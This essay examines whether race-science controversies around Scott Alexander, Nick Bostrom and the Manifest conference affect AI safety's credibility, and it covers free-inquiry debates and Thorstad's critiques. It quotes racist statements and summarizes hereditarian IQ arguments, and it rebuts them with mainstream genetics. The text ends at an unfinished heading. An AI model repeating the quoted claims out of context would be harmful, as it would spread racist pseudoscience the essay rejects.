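# Do race-science controversies in effective altruism and rationalism damage the credibility of AI safety?

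## What did Scott Alexander and Nick Bostrom write, and how did people react?

Several people who shaped the early study of risks from artificial intelligence have also written about race and intelligence, or given a platform to others who do. The disputes that followed in two overlapping communities, effective altruism and rationalism, raise the question of whether AI safety is less credible as a result. AI safety is the research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including human extinction. Its credibility can mean how far people trust AI safety researchers and their claims (actual credibility) or how far they have good reason to (warranted credibility). These can differ, since a field can lose trust over something that has no bearing on its arguments, or keep trust it has not earned.

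Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. It started with a focus on global poverty and became an early funder of AI safety work and a recruiter for the field. The rationalist community grew up around the site LessWrong and related blogs. The New Atlantis' *Rational Magic* traces it to Overcoming Bias, a blog about how people deceive themselves, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had left by 2009 for his own site, LessWrong. Yudkowsky was among the first to argue that a sufficiently capable AI might kill everyone, and LessWrong hosted much of the early debate over that claim. Many AI safety researchers came to the field through one of these communities.

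### "Human biodiversity" and the genetics

Some people call the view that races differ genetically in traits such as intelligence "human biodiversity", or HBD. Critics say this is a new name for race science, their term for claims, presented as science, that races form a natural hierarchy of ability.

Mainstream geneticists reject this view. Lala and Feldman (2024), in *Genes, culture, and scientific racism*, summarize how genetic data refute the idea that human populations have a racial substructure. The view depends on several claims all being true, which *Celebrating 50 years since Lewontin's apportionment of human diversity* (2022) lists: that pronounced genetic differences separate the races, that differences between populations in complex traits trace straightforwardly to genes, and that those differences have a simple basis in past adaptation. The geneticist Richard Lewontin weakened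 the first claim in 1972, when he found that about 85 percent of human genetic variation lies within populations and only about 6 percent lies between the groups that people conventionally call races.

The second claim usually relies on heritability, the share of the variation in a trait within one population that is associated with genetic variation. Intelligence test scores are substantially heritable, but that doesn't establish what causes a gap between two groups. Lewontin illustrated this with a bag of mixed seed sown in two plots, one with rich soil and one with poor. Genes could account for all the variation in height within each plot while the soil accounted for the whole difference between them. Lala, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Impediments to countering racist pseudoscience*, accept that there may be substantial and persistent gaps between racialized groups on IQ tests, but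 say it is incorrect to infer genetic causes from them. Greenspan (2022), in *Genes, Heritability, 'Race', and Intelligence*, grants that genetic variation can influence measures of cognitive function, but calls the inferences some people draw from this about racial differences "highly dubious". He sees no compelling reason to put much effort into measuring mean differences between groups whose boundaries nobody can properly define.

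Few people dispute that average test scores differ between groups. HBD is the separate claim that genes explain part of the difference.

### Scott Alexander's 2014 email

Scott Alexander is the pen name of Scott Siskind, a Bay Area psychiatrist who started the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013 and has written its successor, Astral Codex Ten, since 2021. Lewis-Kraus (2020) reported in the *New Yorker* that Slate Star Codex held several million words of essays, fiction and book reviews, and that its readers had written at least as many in the comments. Alexander has no technical role in AI safety, but he has been one of the main people explaining it to general readers. He wrote a widely shared introduction to superintelligence, and in 2025 he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a much-discussed scenario in which humans lose control of AI within a few years.

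On 20 February 2014 Scott Alexander emailed Topher Brennan, an online acquaintance, to continue their Facebook argument about neoreaction. Neoreactionaries were a loose group of bloggers who rejected democracy and equality and often favoured monarchy. Curtis Yarvin was the best known of them. Alexander had already published a long "Anti-Reactionary FAQ" against them, but in the email he gave eight numbered points explaining why he thought they were still worth reading.

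Alexander's first point was that "HBD is probably partially correct or at least very non-provably not-correct." In support, he linked to a long Occidental Ascent blog post arguing that the test-score gap between Black and white Americans probably has a large heritable part, and to a post by Steve Sailer, a prominent HBD blogger, about a survey of psychometricians. Alexander then asked Brennan never to tell anyone he had said this. If Brennan did, Alexander wrote, he would probably leave the Internet forever or seek "some sort of horrible revenge".

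Further down, he suggested that "race issues" had helped discredit IQ tests, that employers and others had then relied on college degrees instead, and that debt and social immobility had followed. He thought accusations of racism and sexism were used to attack unconventional groups, including rationalists. He called neoreactionary writing "a vast stream of garbage with occasional nuggets of absolute gold" and named HBD among the important things he had learned from it. He gave several motives for criticizing the movement publicly. Posts on neoreaction or gender drew about five times his usual traffic. He also wanted neoreactionaries to drop the talk of monarchy and feudalism and keep what was correct, and he wanted to spread "the good parts" of their thought. He wrote that becoming a neoreactionary himself would be stupid and would also make it harder to reach other readers.

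The fullest public commentary on the email, *The Scott Alexander Email* by segyges, is hostile. segyges goes through the email link by link and concludes that Alexander believed Black Americans to be "probably genetically stupid", valued neoreactionaries chiefly for saying so, and hid his real opinions to promote them. The commentary is strongest on the first point. Given what Alexander linked to, "HBD" in the email is hard to read as anything milder than a partly genetic explanation of the Black-white gap. His request for secrecy also shows that he was holding back in public. Other parts of the commentary go well beyond the evidence in the email. segyges suggests that an item about the decline of modern poetry may really be a complaint about Black students entering universities, and attributes to Alexander a belief in white supremacy that he never states. segyges also explains Alexander's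 refusal to join the movement as pure tactics, though "stupid" was the first reason he gave.

Brennan published the email in February 2021 because he thought Alexander was being dishonest about his relationship to neoreaction. Nobody has independently authenticated it, but it is reasonable to treat it as Alexander's. He is not known to have denied writing it, and he declined to comment when the philosopher David Thorstad, one of his main critics on this subject, asked him whether it was genuine.

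### The *New York Times* article

Brennan acted within days of a *New York Times* article that had been in progress since early 2020. Cade Metz, a technology reporter at the paper, had worked out Alexander's surname and meant to print it. Alexander, a psychiatrist, objected that his patients should not be able to follow his daily thoughts, and said he feared stalkers. In June 2020 he deleted his blog in protest. In *Statement on New York Times Article*, he put the readership of his farewell post at 513,000. He then left his job, rearranged his life so that exposure would do less harm, and resumed blogging under his own name in early 2021. Metz's article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", came out on 13 February.

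Metz presented Slate Star Codex as the centre of the rationalist community and as a guide to how Silicon Valley thinks, and he discussed at length the worry that the blog led readers towards the far right. He also covered AI safety, describing Yudkowsky as a "polemicist and self-described AI researcher" and writing that the founders of the AI company DeepMind shared the rationalists' fear of AI and so felt they were among the few prepared to build it safely. In *A grand anticlimax*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2021), who had spent many hours helping Metz, wrote that this made an ordinary concern for safety sound "vaguely sinister". He pointed out that recognized AI experts such as Stuart Russell credit Yudkowsky with a central role in the field.

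The dispute over race centred on two sentences by Metz. He wrote that in one post Alexander had "aligned himself with Charles Murray", co-author of *The Bell Curve* (1994), who proposed a link between race and IQ. He added that in another post Alexander had noted Murray's belief that Black people are genetically less intelligent than white people. Alexander replied by quoting the first post, in which he agrees with Murray that a 55-year-old trucker in Kentucky probably cannot learn to code, and that the answer to such poverty is a guaranteed income. The passage is not about race, though it briefly touches on heredity when Alexander writes that neither of them would reduce *all* class differences to it. His later summary, that he had merely agreed with Murray that poverty was bad, therefore understates what the passage says.

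Aaronson complained that Metz had made no false statements but had insinuated a great deal by leaving out context. In March 2024 the rationalist blogger ZMD put much the same point to Metz in person. In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*, ZMD called the Murray passage an attempt at guilt by association. Metz answered that what he had written was true and that Alexander and his community often discussed these subjects. He also said there was a "dancing around those areas" that his wider reporting supported, even where that reporting did not appear in the article.

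Both men had a point. The evidence as printed was poor, because a reader would take the first sentence to mean that Alexander had sided with Murray on race, and he had not done so in that post. But a few days later the email confirmed the suspicion that he took hereditarian claims about race seriously, at least in 2014, so people who had dismissed the article as a smear were wrong about his views.

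Anger over the surname made this harder to see at the time. The Scholar's Stage's *The Framers and the Framed* separates seven questions that people were running together. It concludes, among other things, that naming Alexander was wrong and that Metz misrepresented the blog, but not out of malice. Alexander believed that the New York Times was retaliating for his protest. The Scholar's Stage found talk of a "hit job" conspiratorial and blamed a reporter who had fitted an unfamiliar community into a story his editors already wanted. Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* accused the Times of misinforming its readers and criticized it for refusing Alexander the anonymity it had recently granted in roughly similar cases. Noahpinion's *Silicon Valley isn't full of fascists* objected that Metz had wrongly painted the technology industry as right-wing. Metz defended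 publishing the surname by saying that he had found it in under five minutes, and that a writer with Alexander's influence could not expect the Times to withhold an obvious fact. As proof of that influence, he mentioned that Slate Star Codex turns up in OpenAI's response to Elon Musk's lawsuit.

Because of the privacy argument, many rationalists first encountered the subject of Alexander's views on race as an attack on a friend. The argument has no bearing on what those views were.

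### What Alexander has written since

Alexander has since returned to race and IQ under his own name, and more openly than before. In the spring of 2024 he reviewed *The Origins of Woke*, in which the right-wing writer Richard Hanania argues that US civil rights law is harmful and is the source of "wokeness". Alexander agreed with much of the argument that the law is harmful, but found little support for the claim that it produced wokeness. He also noted that Hanania never says why racial inequality persists, though the case for civil rights law depends on the answer. Alexander listed four explanations: present discrimination, the legacy of past discrimination, culture, and IQ differences that may be partly genetic. He said none of them were "great options", and ended the fourth with a joke about loving Hitler, apparently mocking how such a view sounds to others.

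Alexander is more direct in a parenthesis later in the review, where he says he thinks Hanania privately believes "race realism" (another name for HBD) is most likely true. He says he generally opposes calling people out for this, because people should be free to hide beliefs they would be punished for. He adds that he sympathizes with some such positions and places "medium probability on some weak forms of them". This is hedged and somewhat weaker than his "probably partially correct" of 2014, but it is still far from the geneticists' verdict, and he offers no evidence for it in the review.

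In January 2025 Alexander published *How To Stop Worrying And Learn To Love Lynn's National IQ Estimates*. Richard Lynn, a psychologist, tried to estimate the average IQ of every country, often from small and unrepresentative samples. His estimates ran from 60 for Malawi to 108 for Singapore. Alexander argued that anti-racists should welcome these figures. Black Americans average about 85 on IQ tests and white Americans about 100. If genes caused the whole gap, he reasoned, Africans should also score around 85, because their genes are similar to those of Black Americans. If schooling, nutrition and health caused it, Africans should score far lower in a country like Malawi, where some children still starve and only 40 percent of students finish eighth grade. On this reasoning, a score of 60 suggests that the cause is environmental and that better food, health care and schools could bring large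 gains.

Alexander said explicitly that this argument shows only that the genetic share is below 100 percent, not that it is zero. As he noted, practically nobody had claimed it was 100 percent (Murray's own estimate is 50). The argument also works only if Lynn's numbers measure roughly the same thing in Malawi as in America. Commenters challenged this assumption, and Alexander answered them in *Highlights From The Comments On Lynn And IQ*. He conceded that he had failed to stress that IQ may stop predicting practical ability among people with almost no schooling, and that his remark about shared genes had been misleading, given Africa's diversity. The demographer Lyman Stone objected that Malawi's subsistence farmers make precise, well-optimized decisions about seed and fertilizer, and that an average IQ of 60 would put a large share of the population at levels where people can barely function.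 Alexander replied that IQ must stop being a reliable guide to practical skills somewhere in that range, which makes the estimates considerably less interesting.

Another commenter complained that Alexander had been far too mild about Lynn, who called himself a racist and edited *Mankind Quarterly*, a journal whose founders included the Nazi geneticist Otmar von Verschuer. Alexander wrote that he was not contesting any of it. He still held that later research had confirmed the general pattern, citing World Bank learning data and a preprint by people he described as affiliated with Lynn and with scientific racism. Most EAs would agree with the Lynn post's conclusion that poor countries need better nutrition and schooling, but critics are troubled by the willingness to base it on a source like Lynn.

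### Nick Bostrom's email and apology

Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, is more central to AI safety than Alexander. He introduced the concept of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute, which Oxford closed in 2024. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the case for AI risk widely known.

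In 1996, as a student in London, Bostrom posted to the Extropians mailing list, an unmoderated forum about future technology, in a thread on offensive styles of communication. *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, reproduces most of the message. Bostrom wrote that he liked an "uncompromisingly objective" way of speaking. His example was the sentence "Blacks are more stupid than whites", which he said he liked and thought true. From what he had read, he thought Black people probably had a lower average IQ than mankind in general, though he said he might be wrong about the facts. He did not mention genes, and he denied disliking Black people or thinking it fair to treat them badly. Most listeners, he wrote, would hear only hatred in the sentence, and he used a racial slur to spell out what they would hear. He called such bluntness "laudable"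 but said it would work badly on outsiders and could harm the speaker.

On 9 January 2023, Bostrom published the message himself after hearing that someone was searching the list's archives for embarrassing material. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he first warned of "smear campaigns" and then completely repudiated the "disgusting email". He called his use of the slur repulsive and said he had apologized within 24 hours at the time. He wrote that the email "does not accurately represent my views, then or now", but did not explain how this fits with his statement in 1996 that he thought the sentence was true.

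Bostrom then wrote that unequal access to education, nutrients and basic health care is deeply unfair and sometimes produces disparities in "skills and cognitive capacity", and that he had given many thousands of pounds to charities that fight this. He said that whether genes also contribute to differences between groups was outside his expertise and of no particular interest to him, and that he would leave the question to people with more relevant knowledge. He wrote that he did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", and recalled the atrocities committed in its name. But he noted that bioethicists sometimes use the word to cover genetic screening of embryos in IVF. He favoured wide parental choice there, including some uses that count as enhancement rather than therapy.

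Within days, an Oxford spokesperson told Cherwell that the university was investigating and condemned the views in the strongest possible terms. The Faculty of Philosophy rejected "both the views themselves and the abhorrent language". Deborah Ogunnoiki, a Black classics student, told the paper she was terrified that someone who might have taught her would casually suggest her race made her less intelligent. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences and its online forum, condemned Bostrom's words and said that all people count equally.

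EA Forum users disagreed about Bostrom's apology. Objectors said that he had withdrawn the slur and the tone but not the claim about intelligence, and that his passage on eugenics answered a charge the email did not raise. Defenders replied that he had been a student when he wrote the email, had apologized at once, and was being honest in not taking a position on an empirical question outside his field. Some defenders thought the Centre's statement was worse than the apology, because they believed the statement put public relations ahead of truth.

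The objectors read Bostrom's apology correctly. He affirmed that environment matters but left the genetic explanation open for experts to debate, although the geneticists who write on it regard the inference as unsound. The apology neither endorses HBD nor commits him to it. He could have answered most of the objection by adding a sentence on where the science stands.

Oxford finished its investigation on 10 August 2023. According to an excerpt that Bostrom added to his apology page, the university told him that it did not consider him a racist or think that he held racist views, and that it believed his apology was sincere. Bostrom chose the excerpt, which contains an ellipsis, so the public knows the university's conclusions but not its reasoning.

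## Why did the Manifest conference invite speakers linked to race science, and does open inquiry justify it?

Critics of Manifest object to the people a community chose to invite, whereas the disputes over Alexander and Bostrom were about the two men's own writing.

Manifest is an annual festival in Berkeley, California, for people who like prediction markets. These markets let people bet on whether something will happen, and the price of a bet serves as an estimate of the probability that it will. Manifold, which runs an online prediction market, held the first festival in September 2023. Its announcement, *Forecasting Festival hosted by Manifold*, addressed "Everyone in the forecasting, EA, and LW communities" (LW is LessWrong). The programme ranges well beyond forecasting. According to the published schedule, the first afternoon in 2024 offered a choice between a talk on the future of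 prediction markets and a discussion of anthropics, the study of how to reason from the fact that one exists.

No AI safety organization runs Manifest, but the conference overlaps heavily with the AI safety community. It rents Lighthaven, a venue operated by Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that also runs LessWrong. Its 57 featured speakers in 2024 included Yudkowsky and three other well-known writers on AI risk, Nate Soares, Katja Grace and Ajeya Cotra. The list also included Alexander; Richard Hanania, whose book Alexander had reviewed that spring; Jonathan Anomaly, a philosopher who wrote the paper "Defending Eugenics"; Razib Khan, a writer on genetics; Steve Hsu, a physicist who co-founded an embryo-screening company; and Malcolm and Simone Collins, who campaign for higher birth rates.

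Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone, has said that he rents Lighthaven to almost anyone who pays enough and does not endorse all his tenants. The rental alone would reveal little about AI safety, but Habryka also thought Manifest was great and said he would subsidize it, and prominent AI safety researchers were among its main attractions.

### The first invitation to Hanania

In August 2023, a few weeks before the first Manifest, HuffPost revealed that Hanania had written white-nationalist commentary under a pseudonym in the early 2010s. Hanania disowned it. One of the festival's speakers withdrew because Hanania was invited, and Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold, replied on 1 September in a letter, Manifold's *In response to a Manifest conference speaker withdrawing* (2023). Chen wrote that he had invited Hanania mainly for supporting forecasting. The two had worked together on a forecasting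 tournament, and Chen thought Hanania's write-up of whether left-wing or right-wing forecasters had done better was fair and data-driven. He also believed in second chances and thought a prediction market should be neutral ground, since it needs people who disagree enough to bet against each other.

He ended by urging the speaker to come anyway: "Imagine if the only speakers in attendance were those who agreed with Hanania!" According to Thorstad, protests led the organizers to turn Hanania's talk into a book signing. They invited him back as a special guest the next year.

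### The *Guardian* article and an attendee's account

Shortly after the 2024 festival, the *Guardian* published "Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties. FTX wants its $5m back", by Jason Wilson and Ali Winston. Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave heavily to EA causes, and went to prison for fraud after the exchange collapsed. The article alleged that Lightcone had used his money to buy Lighthaven, and that conferences there had given a platform to racists, misogynists and eugenicists.

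Quillette's *In Defence of Manifest 2024* (2024), by an attendee, lists mistakes in the *Guardian* article. Wilson and Winston described Manifund, a grant programme that Chen started, as a prediction market. Habryka said they also misidentified the organization behind the company that owns Lighthaven (it was the Center for Applied Rationality) and were wrong that he was the company's registered agent and that FTX money had paid for the property. The FTX claim was less settled than the others, because a lawsuit claimed that FTX funds had paid for part of the purchase. Wilson and Winston also reported that Habryka had not answered a request for comment, but he said he never got one. The *Guardian* took nearly two days to make corrections.

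These errors are embarrassing, but they concern money and ownership, and Hanania, Anomaly and Khan were on the organizers' own list of speakers. Quillette also defended the speakers. It is right that Anomaly uses "eugenics" for voluntary choices such as screening embryos, and that many readers will take the word to mean forced sterilization or worse. Its defense of Hanania is less convincing. It says he has moved substantially towards mainstream liberalism, but Chen himself found some of his Twitter posts "quite distasteful".

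The pseudonymous attendee who wrote *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024* (2024) had a very good time and thought the *Guardian* article flawed and some of its descriptions unfair, but still agreed with its central claim that the event "platformed a lot of problematic people". The attendee counted eight people who belonged under the label of eugenics or HBD among the special guests of Manifest and LessOnline, a gathering for bloggers held at Lighthaven the week before. The count leaves out Alexander and Hsu, whom the attendee thought sympathetic to some HBD beliefs. A member of the Lighthaven team said that more than 70 speakers were invited across the whole season, so the eight made up about a tenth of them.

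The attendee was more bothered by the audience these guests drew. People curious about HBD would use euphemisms, such as saying they were interested in "demographics", to test how receptive newcomers were. Curtis Yarvin, the neoreactionary blogger, did not attend but held an afterparty at his house, where the attendee saw nearly all of the "vaguely racist" crowd, along with many people who had probably come out of curiosity. This is one person's impression, but the Lighthaven team member, who disputed other parts of the account at length, accepted that the attendee had met people who were into HBD. The team member also said that Manifest was far more eager than any of the venue's other clients to invite "edgy" speakers.

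### Chen's explanation

Chen replied within days. He said he had chosen about 40 of the roughly 60 special guests himself, and asked people to be angry with him rather than with his colleagues or the venue. He wrote that he looked for people who were notable, had something interesting to share, would enjoy the festival, and would interest the people attending. He cared much more about whether speakers had something to add than whether they had "no skeletons in their closet".

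A couple of months before the festival, he and his co-organizers had also discussed whether they had invited too many controversial people. He feared what he called evaporative cooling, in which too many provocative guests lead reasonable people to stay home, making the next gathering more extreme. To counter this, he invited people who were "warm, kind and gracious", including Grace and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and he later thought he could have done more of this. In a later podcast interview, he said that some people had probably come because the speaker list made Manifest look like the place to argue about race.

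In 2025 a critic pressed Chen about why several of his speakers endorsed HBD. Chen answered that he knew "approximately nothing" about it and guessed at what the term meant. He said that, as far as he knew, none of the speakers had come to talk about it. He was open to the criticism that he had neglected to research what such invitations might lead to, though he felt he had a lot to manage.

Nothing suggests that Chen invited people in order to promote race science. He picked guests one at a time because they were interesting, and didn't look closely at what several of them had in common. This explanation is more innocent than some critics assume, but it is odd coming from an organizer who was already worried about the mix of guests.

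### How much of the programme was controversial?

Chen described the sessions and guests as mostly uncontroversial. One commenter checked this against Saturday's public sign-ups and classed four sessions as controversial. Sign-ups were 57 for the Collinses' session, 60 for Anomaly's, 76 for Khan's, and 86 for one by Gene Smith, who writes about genetic enhancement. Smith's session was the most popular in its time slot, and each of the others came second, usually out of five or six sessions. The commenter concluded that a neutral observer would have seen eugenics as a major topic of the festival, though well behind forecasting.

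Habryka replied that Manifest had about 7,000 sign-ups. The four sessions account for 279 of them, or 4 percent. The commenter objected that the total includes dinners and parties, which shouldn't count as evidence of what the talks were about. Habryka offered to bet that the topic would not be among the top ten. Another attendee had gone to some of the four sessions without signing up, because the list of names was public, so the figures for those sessions may be too low.

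The coding is also open to question. The commenter called the label on Smith's session tentative because it was based on a post by Smith about enhancement. Without that session, the total falls to 193. More importantly, the category was "eugenics or eugenics-adjacent", and a person can favour screening embryos for disease or intelligence without holding any view about race, although such screening raises serious ethical questions. The figures support Chen's "mostly" and show that the disputed speakers drew good crowds on the main day, but they don't measure how much anyone talked about race.

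### The people who stay away

Some people were already staying away because of the guest list. Peter Wildeford, a professional forecaster who was running an AI think tank, was close to the ideal guest for a forecasting festival with an interest in AI. He told the organizers that he did not attend because of people whose "edgy" opinions might be fun for others but were not fun for him. He wanted to talk about forecasting, not to help "balance out" someone like Hanania. A researcher in prediction science said they would also hesitate to go if the next guest list looked similar. Including the speaker who withdrew in 2023, three people are on record as having stayed away or being reluctant to attend, and nobody knows how many others stayed away without saying so.

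Wildeford's first example was wrong. He said Hanania thought using they/them pronouns was worse than genocide, but in the essay Hanania describes getting angrier about pronouns than about genocide and calls this "deranged". Wildeford withdrew the example and apologized. He then relied on a tweet by Hanania, which he read as saying that Black people are animals who need mass surveillance. When another participant asked about the tweet, Hanania answered that by "animals" he had meant criminals and people who make excuses for them, that he knew how it looked, and that he had written it without thinking. Some people in the discussion believed him, while others thought the racial reading was the natural one.

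The fullest defence of Hanania's presence came from the pseudonymous blogger Tracing Woodgrains, another featured speaker. He granted that Hanania is often deliberately provocative and says offensive things about race. But Hanania had promoted Tracing Woodgrains's defence of surrogacy and invited him onto a podcast to talk about leaving Mormonism and about his sexuality. Hanania also argues for prediction markets, open borders and farmed animal welfare to a mostly right-wing audience. Critics think that inviting him brings far-right ideas into the mainstream, but Tracing Woodgrains suggested that the far right sees Hanania as bringing EA ideas to them. If Wildeford would come only if Hanania did not, Tracing Woodgrains would rather Wildeford stayed away.

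That is a real argument for Hanania, because it is based on something specific he contributes. But making it means accepting the trade-off that Chen had hoped to avoid. Chen's plan for keeping the festival balanced depended on people like Wildeford attending to provide that balance, and the burden would have fallen on them.

### Manifest in 2025 and 2026

The organizers kept inviting speakers linked to race science after 2024. The website for Manifest (2025) listed Hanania, Hsu and Cremieux, a pseudonymous blogger who often writes about race and IQ, among its likely guests. It also listed Soares and the AI safety educator Rob Miles. By then David Chee was head organizer and Chen was an adviser. Thorstad reports that Hanania, Hsu and Cremieux all spoke that year, and that Khan, Cremieux and Hsu spoke in June 2026. He is a critic and offers these names only as examples, so we cannot tell from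 them whether the share of such speakers rose or fell. But the invitations of 2023 and 2024 were not a lapse, since the organizers made similar ones after hearing the objections.

### Decoupling and contextualizing

Many defenders of Manifest think its critics break a basic rule of good discussion by failing to judge ideas apart from who holds them and what others might do with them. The vocabulary for this argument comes from an earlier dispute about race and IQ, a long public row between the podcaster Sam Harris and the journalist Ezra Klein that followed Harris's interview with Charles Murray. Quillette (2018) noted that Harris and Klein disagreed about little. Neither took a position on whether genes contribute to the racial IQ gap, both thought Murray should not be silenced, and neither supported his social policies. In an essay, the blogger John Nerst suggested that they were divided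 over whether the gap was a matter of science or of politics. *The context is conflict* (2018) summarizes Nerst's finding as a clash between two general ways of thinking.

Nerst called the first way decoupling. The science writer Tom Chivers, quoted in *Tom Chivers has a theory about the latest Dawkins kerfuffle* (2020), says that a person who is comfortable with decoupling can say "if we accept that IQ is heritable, then" and follow the consequences without endorsing the premise. Other people think an idea is harder to separate from its context. If a speaker tells them "By X, I don't mean Y", they will still hear Y.

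Chris Leong's LessWrong post *Decoupling vs Contextualizing Norms* turned this into a pair of norms. Under decoupling norms, people are entitled to have their claims judged on whether they are true, without having to address wider implications. Under contextualizing norms, a responsible speaker has to weigh some of those implications before deciding what to say. Nerst observed that contextualizers tend to see decouplers as lacking empathy for the people under threat, while decouplers tend to see contextualizers as biased and unable to think straight.

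Suppose an organizer is deciding whether Hanania should speak about his forecasting tournament. A decoupler asks whether the talk will be accurate and useful, and sees no reason to reject him over his old pseudonymous articles, because they have no bearing on whether left-wing forecasters beat right-wing ones. A contextualizer also asks how the speaker list will affect a Black forecaster's decision to buy a ticket, who else will come because of Hanania, and what standing he will gain from being featured. The decoupler invites him, but the contextualizer probably does not.

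The contrast is not absolute. In a reply to Leong, the LessWrong writer Zack M. Davis argued that everyone takes some context into account and that people really disagree about which context is relevant. The way Manifest chose its guests supports his argument. Its organizers kept a list of people they would refuse to admit because of past conduct, and Chen chose some guests for their warmth, so he was judging more than the quality of the talks.

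One commenter under *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024* argued that "controversial" is the wrong word for beliefs that some of the people present are inferior. Such beliefs, the commenter said, harm those people's standing at the event, which heated disagreement over nuclear power or quantum mechanics does not. Another commenter rejected the distinction because any belief will put somebody off, and called demands to remove a speaker a heckler's veto. But learning that a speaker thinks people of your race are probably less intelligent is different from finding a speaker's opinion foolish. Organizers can give weight to that difference without giving every offended person a veto.

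### Free inquiry and the choice of speakers

Chen titled the first reason in his 2023 letter "Rule thinkers in, not out", after a 2019 essay by Alexander. Alexander imagines a box that produces scientific hypotheses, half of them false and the other half true and as important as relativity. The box would be enormously valuable despite its errors, because people could test the hypotheses and discard the false ones. He thinks we should likewise value original thinkers for their best ideas instead of dismissing them for their worst.

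This is good advice for a reader, but it works less well for someone choosing guests, because a speaker's bad ideas, unlike the box's, can do harm by driving away other people who have good ones. The advice also depends on someone testing the ideas. Geneticists have tested the main inferences behind HBD and found them unsound, as the previous section described, so on this subject they have already done most of the sorting that Alexander asks for.

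The philosopher Nathan Cofnas makes a more direct case for studying group differences. In a 2020 article he predicted that researchers would soon identify many of the genetic variants behind individual differences in intelligence, and said we should be prepared to find that these variants are unevenly distributed between populations and explain part of the gap in test scores. If so, he argued, policies that assume purely environmental causes may fail, and much scholarship based on the same assumption will be wrong. Refusing to study the question would also leave society without a considered moral response if researchers did find such differences. This argument requires only that the finding be possible, so it is a reasonable case against banning research but gives no reason to think the hereditarian view likely.

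In 2016, the philosopher of science Janet Kourany argued for tighter restrictions on research into cognitive differences by race and gender. For centuries, scientists have claimed that women are intellectually inferior to men and Black people to white people. These claims keep coming back even though other scientists have repeatedly corrected them, and research has documented the harm that publishing them does. Kourany agrees that freedom of research is vitally important, but she thinks the constraints everyone already accepts on it justify these restrictions. However, a broad restriction would also hinder studies that refute hereditarian claims, because they too are research into cognitive differences.

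Someone who sides entirely with Cofnas can still object to Manifest's guest list. Cofnas and Kourany disagree about whether scientists should be free to investigate a question. Manifest was not investigating it, and by Chen's account nobody had come to speak about it. Hanania, Khan and Cremieux publish to large audiences with or without a festival, and anybody could buy a ticket to Manifest. The organizers saw choosing guests as central to their job. In Manifold's *The recipe for a festival with a median score of 10/10*, one of them reports spending about 70 percent of their preparation time contacting people and pleading with them to come. When organizers plead with one person and not another, they are judging who deserves an audience, and a right to inquire doesn't settle who does.

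The usual answer to bad speech is more speech, on the assumption that the truth will win in a community that cares about it. *EA should unequivocally condemn race science* counters that some lines of inquiry distort the community that is supposed to judge them, and quotes the attendee's account of Manifest as an example. Some critics go further and say that activists recruit by exploiting decoupling norms, which call for judging each idea in isolation from its context. A host who insists on these norms cannot object when someone raises the same idea with one newcomer after another to see who responds. The attendee's account fits this pattern, but it is weak evidence of an organized effort, and people may sound out strangers just to find friends who agree with them.

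Leong, who wants to preserve spaces for decoupled discussion, concedes much of the point. He writes that if you have good reason to think someone is using true statements as a weapon against a group, it would be "shockingly naive" to let them hold you to strict decoupling. He also warns that people too readily treat anything they dislike as part of an agenda. Chen's fear of evaporative cooling is a milder version of the critics' argument. Evaporative cooling can happen without recruiters if some people come for the arguments about race and others stop coming because of them.

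Open inquiry therefore does not justify the guest list as a whole, though some of the invitations can be defended individually. Brian Chau, whom critics also objected to, came to debate the activist Holly Elmore on whether to pause AI development or speed it up, and Habryka suggested that people who represent an opposing camp should have something like diplomatic immunity. Hanania's forecasting work is likewise a reason to invite him. Wildeford, who never asked for a ban, told the organizers that they had every right to run the conference their way but seriously underrated how much it was hurting them.

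## Do the critics' arguments reach AI safety, or are they guilt by association?

Guilt by association means discrediting a person or claim only because of a link to someone or something disreputable. An accountant's friendship with a company's treasurer doesn't make the accountant's sums wrong, but it is a good reason to have someone else audit the company. So whether the critics commit this fallacy depends on what they conclude from the race controversies. Thorstad draws conclusions mostly about the communities, while the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres apply theirs to the whole effort to build advanced AI.

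### Thorstad's series on human biodiversity

Thorstad teaches philosophy at Vanderbilt University and used to work at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a research centre with close ties to EA. On his blog, Reflective Altruism, he runs a series called "Human biodiversity" (HBD). In *Blog update*, Thorstad (2024) said the series was about the impact of HBD on EA and neighbouring communities, and the harm people do by debating and promoting race science.

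Part 1 of Thorstad's series introduces the subject, Part 2 (27 June 2024) covers the first two Manifest festivals, Part 3 covers Hanania, and Part 4 (31 October 2024) covers Alexander. Thorstad then planned to write several posts on the communities around Astral Codex Ten and LessWrong before discussing the EA Forum. Part 7, on LessWrong, came out on 18 April 2025.

He thinks HBD plays a smaller role in many parts of EA than among rationalists, but is still important in some. He makes his arguments about existential risk in academic papers, where race plays no part, and does not offer the series as evidence about AI risk.

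*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) disputes a calculation by Bostrom. If a billion people live on Earth at any given time for the next billion years, the future holds about 10<sup>16</sup> lives. Cutting the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. Thorstad objects that this is the chance of extinction over all ten million centuries together. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century must be below about two in a million. Many longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority, put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent. The reduction that looks tiny therefore requires cutting the risk per century about 100,000-fold, mostly in centuries that nobody alive can influence.

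Thorstad also objects that people who estimate the value of reducing one danger ignore the others. In a published model, biosecurity spending cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When he added a total extinction risk of 20 percent per century, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000, because a humanity that escaped a pandemic would probably soon die of something else. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. If the total risk is only 1 percent per century, the original figures barely change, so the objection is strongest against people who think the total risk is high.

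Thorstad has separately criticized the singularity hypothesis, the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become vastly more intelligent than people. He thinks it rests on growth assumptions that nobody has adequately supported. A reader could accept this criticism and reject what he has written about Alexander, or the reverse.

### Objections to the post on Alexander

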